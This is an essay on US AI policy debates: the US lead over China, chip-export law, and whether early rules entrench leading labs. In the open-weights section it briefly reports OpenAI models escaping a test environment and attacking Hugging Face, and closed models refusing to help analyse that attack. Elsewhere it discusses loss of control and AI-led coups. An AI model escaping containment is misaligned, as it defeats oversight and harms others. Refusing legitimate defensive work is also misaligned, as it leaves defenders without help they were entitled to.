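China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long.

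Both figures support the premise that the American lead is small, though they probably understate that lead. They compare publicly available models, and American labs have stronger unreleased ones. Chinese labs may be holding models back too, but they have far less computing power for training. An open-weight model can also do well on benchmarks because its makers trained it on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025.

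A lab that learns from the leader's models through distillation will probably slow down when the leader does, because it has less to learn from. It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on distillation, but the more it does, the less America would lose by slowing down.

The size of the lead also matters less for some rules than for others. A fixed wait before every release shortens the lead only once, because each model is delayed by the same amount. The June 2026 executive order's 30-day limit on early government access is about a third of a three-month lead. The 90 days in the May draft would have been nearly all of it, or just under half of the lead in cybersecurity. Labs can also use a model internally while they wait to release it.

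A rule that slows development itself is different, because its cost keeps growing. Suppose America leads by L months, China keeps its present pace, and American labs slow to a fraction f of theirs. The lead then lasts

L ÷ (1 − f) months.

| Speed of American labs | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6.5-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 30 months | 65 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 26 months |
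| 50% | 6 months | 13 months |
| Full stop | 3 months | 6.5 months |

This treats the two countries' progress as independent, so it is too pessimistic if Chinese labs advance partly by copying American ones. Even so, it shows why a small American lead is a serious objection to a long pause by America alone, but a weak objection to audits that take up a few percent of a lab's time.

In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The figure compares only two sites, so it is a rough guide to the national gap. It suggests that a Chinese lab could catch up with a paused American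 lab fairly soon but would find it harder to build a large lead.

### Whether Beijing would stop

Tegmark calls the China argument "baloney" because he thinks people who make it confuse two races. The first is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it can control. He said Ball had described this race well in the AI Action Plan, and he is happy for America to run it. The second is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. He calls this a suicide race, and he expects China to stay out of it because the Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow the Party.

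Tegmark supported this with a story from Elon Musk. In the spring of 2023, Musk told senior Chinese officials that if anyone in China built superintelligence, it would run the country instead of the Communist Party. Musk recalled that many of them looked unhappy. Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations within a month.

The timing is less impressive than it sounds, because China was already regulating AI before Musk's trip to Beijing at the end of May 2023. It had rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and its internet regulator had published draft rules for generative AI in April. Those draft rules are largely about what chatbots may say. They show that the Party wants to control information and is willing to burden its own companies to do so. They are weaker evidence that it would give up a military or scientific advantage because of a danger that experts dispute.

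Tegmark's point about thalidomide also weakens his argument about China. If the drug's makers didn't know what it would do, Chinese officials could be just as wrong about a superintelligence. Even if they supervise DeepSeek much more closely than Washington supervises any American lab, as Tegmark believes, they could still misjudge what its systems would do.

A simple model shows how much depends on what each government believes about the risk. Let a controlled superintelligence be worth 1 to the country that gets it first. Let a world in which both countries stop at useful tools be worth r to each, and loss of control be worth 0 to everyone. If q is the chance that the first superintelligence escapes control, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too when

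r > 1 − q.

If r were 0.7, for example, a government would keep to an agreement only if it put q above 30%. Tegmark thinks people would almost certainly lose control under present law, so he sees no reason for either country to cheat. Ball thinks an AI takeover is extremely unlikely. If both governments agreed with him, each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat too. In this respect, the disagreement about China is the same as the disagreement about loss of control.

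The model's result changes if China is certain to go ahead. America then faces the danger whether or not it races, so even a high q is no reason to stay behind unless racing makes an accident more likely. It may well do so, since a lab under pressure has less time for tests.

Ball doubts that governments could cooperate enough to ban superintelligence, but he does not think diplomacy is hopeless. He told 80,000 Hours that Trump might be the most dovish president on China that America would have for quite some time, and was certainly more willing than Biden to make a deal. He also thought human oversight of automated weapons was the most promising subject for an international agreement, partly because earlier statements between governments mention it. The pacing letter he signed in July 2026 calls for more ambitious international work.

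### What coming second would mean

Scott argues that losing would threaten American sovereignty for generations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a more modest claim in June 2026, telling senators that the American lead could be reversed and that the country had to sustain it, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

Ball takes the race with China seriously, but it is not why he opposes most regulation. In his debate with Tegmark, he called AI a national security priority and said it would be "a really big cost" for America to slow itself down while others did not. He then said this was a valid point but not the one he wanted to make, and returned to the faults of regulators. When Shapira asked which future he feared most, he answered "basically tyranny". He said a world in which China became the dominant technological power would be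 bad but "not the worst possible thing".

Ball's position therefore probably doesn't depend on competition with China. Even if Beijing agreed to match every American restriction, he would still expect a licensing agency to serve interest groups and make the rentier state he describes more likely. The competition seems to matter much more to Sacks.

The danger of being second in AI also depends on how quickly armies and companies can use what labs build. If connecting the American military's hardware takes 15 or 20 years, as Ball expects, a few months' lead in models will not decide a war at sea. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he worried about the military adopting AI too slowly, and about officers having to use what are essentially consumer chatbots because labs and the armed forces don't work together closely enough. If he is right, a government worried about China would do more good by fixing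 procurement than by exempting labs from audits.

Cyberattacks are an exception, because an attacker needs little new hardware. A lead of six or seven months is useful here because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. That is also a reason to give trusted partners early access, which the June order provides for, and it can justify a short delay before public release.

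Rob Wiblin warned that the race itself could push armies to hand more and more decisions to AI. It can decide faster than officers can, and armies might rely on it to keep up with their rivals. A single system that ran most of a military could then easily stage a coup. Ball found it hard to imagine a democratic government agreeing to give AI that much control, but said that an autocracy was harder to predict. A commander who sees a rival do it may feel that he has no choice, and commanders in democracies may feel this pressure too.

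### What rules cost

Ball told Tegmark that he had supported AI laws, such as California's SB 53, that in his view placed no substantial burden on development. So even he does not think competition with China rules out every law.

Some rules could help protect the American lead. A three-month lead disappears if a spy copies the trained parameters of the best American model, and copying them is much cheaper than training a rival. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, but it sets no minimum standard. A law that set one would take some engineers' time, but the benefit might be far greater. Safety advocates and China hawks both have good reason to support such a law.

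A long halt to frontier training in America alone is the other extreme, and the race argument against it is strong unless China copies nearly everything or is also willing to stop. Model licences fall somewhere in between. How much they slow American labs depends on how long officials take, and after the summer of 2026 the labs have little reason to assume officials will be quick.

### Who would sell chips to China

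The groups divide differently over chips, and someone's view of rules for American labs is a poor guide to which side they take.

| | Rules for American developers | Advanced chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Opposes mandatory review | Sell |
| Hammond | Stricter oversight of labs | Don't sell |
| Warren | Rein in development | Don't sell |
| Amodei | Let government block unsafe releases, through a process in statute | Don't sell |
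| American Enterprise Institute scholars | Lyons opposes mandatory vetting | Scissors and Wong oppose loopholes |

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips labs use, is the best-known advocate of selling them to China. He accepts some limits for national security, but argues that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) also reports his warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market at home. Huawei could then use the profits to compete with Nvidia elsewhere.

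Huang has an obvious interest here, since he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Amodei told EconoTimes' readers that America should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, and he has an interest too, because his company competes with Chinese labs.

In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), two American Enterprise Institute scholars argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China to exploit. The Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, takes the same side. Another American Enterprise Institute article from the same month answers Huang's point about dependence in its title, "You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab". Beijing seems to want its own chips whatever America sells. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips already handled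 substantial live traffic for one of its models. But weaker chips can answer customers' questions more easily than they can train a frontier model, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia.

Sacks's two positions look inconsistent. If a voluntary 90-day review could endanger the American lead, selling China more computing power should endanger it too. He could reply that winning means getting the world to run on American technology, in which case lost sales and slow product releases are both defeats. American companies do face this competition, since many American businesses already use Chinese open models. But market share would do little to reassure someone who thinks the first country with superintelligence will have a decisive advantage.

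Ball's position on chips is less clear. The AI Action Plan, which he drafted, treats denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security. It recommends using location checks to find diverted chips and selling complete American AI systems to allies. But Ball was a staff member writing for his superiors, and Sacks and Rubio both signed the introduction, so the plan is better evidence of what the administration could agree on than of what Ball thinks.

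Libertarian principles can be used to argue for or against export controls. National defence is one of the few jobs that most libertarians leave to government. But an export control requires a private company to get official permission to sell, and the Trump administration used the same body of law to take Fable away from its customers. A libertarian could also object to the terms on which the government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route.

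Safety advocates mostly favour the chip controls. Mowshowitz called H200 sales unwise when Trump announced them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for tighter rules. But anyone who shares Tegmark's hope that Beijing will hold back has to consider how Beijing sees the controls. When Congress began to move three chip measures into the annual defence bill in July 2026, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Controls might help diplomacy by making China readier to bargain, but they could equally convince it that America means to win rather than to stop.

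### Why timelines matter for chips

Huang's opponents and supporters disagree partly about when the important part of the race will happen. Suppose controls leave China short of chips for five years, but then with a stronger chip industry than it would have built otherwise. If AGI arrives in the third year, America benefits from the controls before they have strengthened China's industry. If AGI arrives in the fifteenth, the chips America withheld are long obsolete and Huawei is a tougher competitor. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming can treat chips as an ordinary export with some military uses.

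Automated research makes computing power even more valuable. In Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's progress, a lab with equally good researchers but only 7% of its rival's computing power for experiments would improve its methods about 30% as fast (0.07^0.45). Once AI does the researchers' work, labour also depends on computing power. A lab with 7% of its rival's computing power for both experiments and labour would improve its methods 7% as fast. This is only an illustration, because the 7% figure compares two data centers and the model leaves out copying. Copying is presumably why a Chinese lab can be three months behind today with so much less hardware. But a follower can't copy what a lab keeps to itself, and the lab that builds the most useful AI for research may not release it.

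A lead in chips can also give a country room to slow down. In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and officials have to decide whether to slow down when the Chinese lab is only two months behind. In one ending, they keep racing and lose control of their AI. In the other, the government pools American companies' computing power, which gives it enough of an advantage to stop and build a safer AI. Hammond's combination of strict oversight at home and scarce chips abroad makes sense for a similar reason. But the lead helps with safety only if officials are willing to give some of it up, which may be hard for a government that has told the public for years that it must stay ahead.

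### Chip-export law in December 2026

The Trump administration approved H200 exports to China in early 2026, on conditions that included an adequate supply in the United States. China could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but smugglers shipped computers containing them to China through other countries, and Chinese companies rented time on them in foreign data centers.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned in November after news of his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose purchases of Nvidia chips are under investigation. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's request. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that officials suspect the former executive had ties to Chinese intelligence, and that Huang says he does not believe she was a Chinese asset. At the December hearing, he acknowledged that people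 were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

The scandal quickly changed the politics, although it has little bearing on whether licensed sales are wise. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10 that lawmakers thought Congress was now more likely to pass the three measures. Nvidia chose to stop selling the H200 in China while Huang was away. No law required this, so the company could in principle resume sales.

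The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also issued a rule that month meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting chips abroad (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers chip exports to five countries from which officials fear chips will be diverted, except those to American-owned customers.

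But the administration has not tightened every control. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the bureau kept on hold a separate rule that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

Congress may soon go further. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott had backed the three measures for the first time. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes their terms and reports that Scott's was the last approval they needed. The measures have a good chance because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, but their passage is not certain. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the bill.

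| Measure | What it does or would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Licences for data centers that serve Chinese companies, and for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | In force since November 19 |
| Affiliates rule | Extends restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Awaiting the defence bill |
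| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Awaiting the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules | Awaiting the defence bill |

The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run, because it affects how many chips Huawei can make. It also best answers Huang, since a protected market is worth less to a company that can't get the machines to make chips for it. The Chip Security Act could help people who want a slowdown as well as those who want to beat China, because any agreement to limit AI would depend on knowing where the chips are, although American tracking would not cover Huawei's chips.

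If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law in January 2027, its 18-month ban would run until July 2028. Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, so by his forecast the ban would probably be in force when it arrives. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about 12 years after the ban would expire.

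## Whether early rules protect the leading companies

In early December 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were begging for limits on free-market competition because they did not trust themselves, or each other, to control what they were building. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) relays the story and suggests another motive, that the companies want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

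This is a fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. But a rule can also protect leading companies when nobody has captured anything. It can do so in three ways:

- Compliance may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the small company gives up more of its revenue.
- Approval may depend on access to officials, which large companies can get more easily.
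- Limits on open-weight models may remove the cheapest alternatives to the leaders' products.

### Two different fears

Libertarians mostly worry that customers will have less choice and that fewer people will try new ideas. The Washington Examiner's 2026 opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford the independent safety tests Amodei wants, and that restrictions on open models would also hurt smaller firms.

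Ball worries more about power. The company he imagined being worth $50 trillion was OpenAI, which he joined the following year. Fifty trillion dollars is well over a year of American economic output and about 50 times Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Ball told 80,000 Hours that South Korea already had a version of this problem, since about 30 families there own companies responsible for something like 60% of the economy.

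Figures like this usually exaggerate companies' share of the economy because they compare national output with sales, which include the cost of whatever a company buys from others. But there is still a political danger, since South Korean presidents have repeatedly pardoned convicted leaders of these family conglomerates, partly on the grounds that the economy needed them.

Ball also said that his early public defences of open-source AI stressed innovation and adoption because those arguments made sense to readers at the time, though his real motive was fear of concentrated power. That fear calls for different remedies than a fear of government barriers does. If government puts up no barriers and one company still wins every customer, many libertarians would see little to object to, but it is the outcome Ball fears. He hopes widely available open models would prevent it, though he doesn't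 know whether they will be good for society.

### What compliance costs

Suppose that complying with a law costs any developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. The figure is illustrative.

| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Just above $500 million | 1% | 1% |
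| $50 million | 10% | None |

The largest company in the table is slightly bigger than Anthropic was in August 2026, when Bloomberg put Anthropic's annual revenue pace at $65 billion. Without an exemption, the share of revenue that the smallest company spends on compliance is 1,360 times the largest company's share. An exemption removes that burden from the smallest company, and a company just above the exemption threshold spends at most 1% of its revenue.

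California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because affiliates' revenue counts, a giant company can't avoid these duties by moving its lab into a small subsidiary. A startup whose revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't face them until the following January.

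The exemption is partial. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. These duties would probably cost far less than $5 million.

The example leaves out delay and legal risk, which could easily matter more. If a startup spends $10 million a month and must wait 30 days for permission to sell its only product, the wait costs it twice as much as a year of compliance. SB 53 requires no such permission, but a licensing law would. A lawsuit could also scare off a small company's investors, while a large company could pay its lawyers and carry on.

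Revenue may also be the wrong thing to compare with the cost, because even a startup with hardly any customers needs a lot of money to train a frontier model. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, and $5 million is at most 5% of that. A startup that only pays to use somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53.

Exempt companies also can't count on staying exempt. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass more legislation. This is a sensible concession to safety, but the 10% burden could return if lawmakers act on it.

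### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on whether technology rules help large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked more than 27,000 top websites and the outside vendors that supplied their web technology. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase was among vendors that use personal data, where Google and Facebook gained market share.

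But Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. Concentration stayed higher only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinised most. So the law helped the largest companies, but outside advertising the benefit lasted only about half a year.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that more than a third of existing apps left when the GDPR took effect and that the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

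The loss is large because nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of launches, which suggests that the GDPR discouraged good ideas as well as bad ones. This is good support for the libertarian argument about innovation, though the study measures the number of apps rather than the largest companies' market share.

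The GDPR may not have caused the whole drop. The law covered any app that handled Europeans' personal data, wherever its developer was, so the study had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store in 2018, and Apple's store had no similar drop under the same law. The estimate of a third is therefore probably too high.

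The same study includes more direct evidence from a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer, so the survey may understate the damage.

The app study is weak evidence about the effects of a law like SB 53. One person can write an app, and legal fees may be enough to make them give up. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the same fees would hardly affect their plans. The study gives more reason to worry about rules that would apply to everyone who adapts a model or builds a product with one.

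The research on websites is more relevant because it shows customers choosing large suppliers when the law changes. A hospital that could be liable for an AI system's mistakes might prefer to buy from the biggest lab, even if the law exempted smaller ones. Ball's audit scheme could have this effect. He expects large businesses to avoid uncertified labs, and in his 2025 version only certified labs would get protection from lawsuits. A small developer might therefore have to pay for an audit to compete.

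### Approval and access to officials

The airline industry is the classic American example of government approval requirements protecting existing companies. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major long-distance airline (a "trunk carrier") in 40 years. The board decided whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that the public didn't.

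Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, and new airlines soon entered the market. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify that airlines and aircraft were safe. The Civil Aeronautics Board's record is therefore a strong argument against letting officials decide how many AI companies there should be, but a weaker one against safety tests. But a safety regulator can still protect existing companies if its tests are secret, or vague enough to give officials discretion.

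When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours free markets, warned that the order's review process could protect the leading companies. In the group's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Stout praised the order for rejecting mandatory licences but thought a voluntary review with classified benchmarks could gradually become compulsory in practice. He also argued that new models seem to get better at finding software flaws in small steps. If each release adds little danger, the review may mainly create "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate".

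Stout compared the order with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption hardware that would have let the government unlock private communications. The comparison supports his fear that security policy can hold back useful technology. It is less helpful for judging whether early rules protect leading companies, because few people wanted the chip and the government dropped the plan before it could protect anyone's market.

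Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute worried about favouritism among the order's "trusted partners", which get new models before the public. In the institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he urged officials to avoid arrangements that privilege selected firms. His objection applies to customers as well as labs, because a bank that could use a new model to fix its software a month before its competitors would benefit from a choice made by officials and a lab.

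Later events support only part of this argument. Officials showed the details of their testing framework only to participating companies, so a newcomer would have had trouble preparing for the tests. However, the framework seems to burden the leading companies most. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. That probably meant models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

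Anthropic's experience with Fable also shows that giving officials discretion can hurt a leading company. But Anthropic could survive losing two models for 19 days while it negotiated with the Commerce Department, whereas a startup with one product might have gone out of business.

### The fight over open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models, and on July 24 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open-weight models in general. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, the letter argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure.

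Commercial interest explains many of the signatures on the open-weights letter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make their money by selling access to models that only they control. But commercial interest doesn't explain all of the signatures, because OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, though Anthropic did not.

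Critics, including Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that banning American businesses from using these models would protect American labs from competition, but said it would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

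He also disputed the letter's claim that open models necessarily favour defenders. Developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, or easily monitor how they use it. Amodei fears that AI could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas preparing a defence would take years.

Supporters of open models have a good example from the same month. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models. They refused for security reasons, so it used open models that it could run itself. This shows that open models can help defenders in cybersecurity, but it does little to answer Amodei's point about biology, where defenders can't fix everyone's vulnerability with a software update.

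Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and no tests for weaker ones. This could amount to a ban on very capable open models, depending on what the testers assume. An open model tested only with its safeguards in place could pass as easily as a closed one, but a very capable one might never pass if testers assume that users will remove the safeguards. Amodei says tests should settle how risky open models are, and he hopes that new training methods will make them safer. But officials would have to choose the assumption before testing, and the leading closed labs have a commercial interest in the stricter one.

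So far the White House has chosen the opposite policy, since its framework exempts open models made by American companies. This protects competition but sacrifices some safety, because an open model with the same hacking ability as a closed one would escape review. The dispute has continued despite the exemption, and on December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs for businesses in many industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

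### Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic had faced this accusation before. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House AI czar, wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, who found the attack "perplexing", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports.

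A week later, Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He said Anthropic preferred a national standard but couldn't wait for Congress. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

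The point about customers is weak, because a lab can want many startups to buy its models and very few to build competing ones. The exemption is much better evidence, because a company that wanted to crush small competitors with paperwork would be unlikely to ask legislators to excuse them from most of it. Amodei overstated the exemption in August 2026, when he wrote that SB 53 did not cover companies below the threshold at all, but their remaining duties are light.

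That August exchange began after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that he had ever said this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier labs and help their smaller competitors. Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in long queues for approval. According to Kahn, Sacks said Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

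Amodei gave the pacing letter as an example because he wants it to limit only the most advanced models while others catch up. Such a limit would narrow the leaders' advantage, but slowing everyone equally would preserve it. If the leading labs arranged the slowdown among themselves, they could also agree to spend less on competing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) therefore calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. It appeared in the Washington Monthly, a liberal magazine, so this suspicion of the labs is not confined to the right.

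Some of Anthropic's own investors are also suspicious. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. As an Anthropic shareholder, he would presumably profit from that oligopoly, so his warning is harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint.

The companies' positions on particular bills do not fit a simple account of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Amodei describes Anthropic as ambivalent about it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors, so Sacks exaggerated when he held Anthropic principally responsible. Anthropic also opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, whereas, according to Amodei, most of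 the industry was still pushing to override state rules in early 2026.

Leading companies would not have fought so many state rules if they generally expected those rules to protect them. They could still hope to shape a single national law in their favor, and their appeals in December are consistent with that. Their motives are hard to establish and may not matter much. A lab can sincerely worry about catastrophe and still profit from the rule it proposes, so the better test is whom the rule would burden.

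### Concentration without regulation

Amodei also makes the safety side's main counterargument, that computing costs concentrate the field regardless of regulation. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power because more computing power produces much more capable models. Recent history supports him. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, American AI companies had faced almost no binding rules on catastrophic risk, apart from a short-lived reporting duty under Biden, yet only a handful of them were building frontier models.

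Rules could still make matters worse. Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, but a city with that many can lose a few with little effect. If computing costs leave room for only five frontier labs, a licensing system that drove out two would do much more harm.

Amodei thinks open models only partly ease the problem, because people still need chips to run them, so some of the power passes to whoever owns the most chips. That is true, but several cloud companies can run the same open model and compete on price, and customers can switch between them. Chinese labs have also stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power, partly through distillation.

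Anthropic wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. It argues for this on national-security grounds, and Trump officials have also accused Chinese companies of copying American models. But Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, stopping it would protect Anthropic from cheap competition far more than SB 53's paperwork does. The open-weights letter defends distillation as a widely used technique, and a carelessly written rule could also restrict American startups that use it with permission.

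The argument about computing costs is more awkward for Ball than for libertarians. If a few companies will dominate without help from government, opposing early rules won't prevent the $50 trillion company he fears. His proposal with Ramakrishnan to regulate only the biggest spenders would at least put the burden on such companies. But officials who oversee only five or ten firms would depend on them for information, and perhaps for their next jobs, which would make it easier for the firms to capture their regulators.
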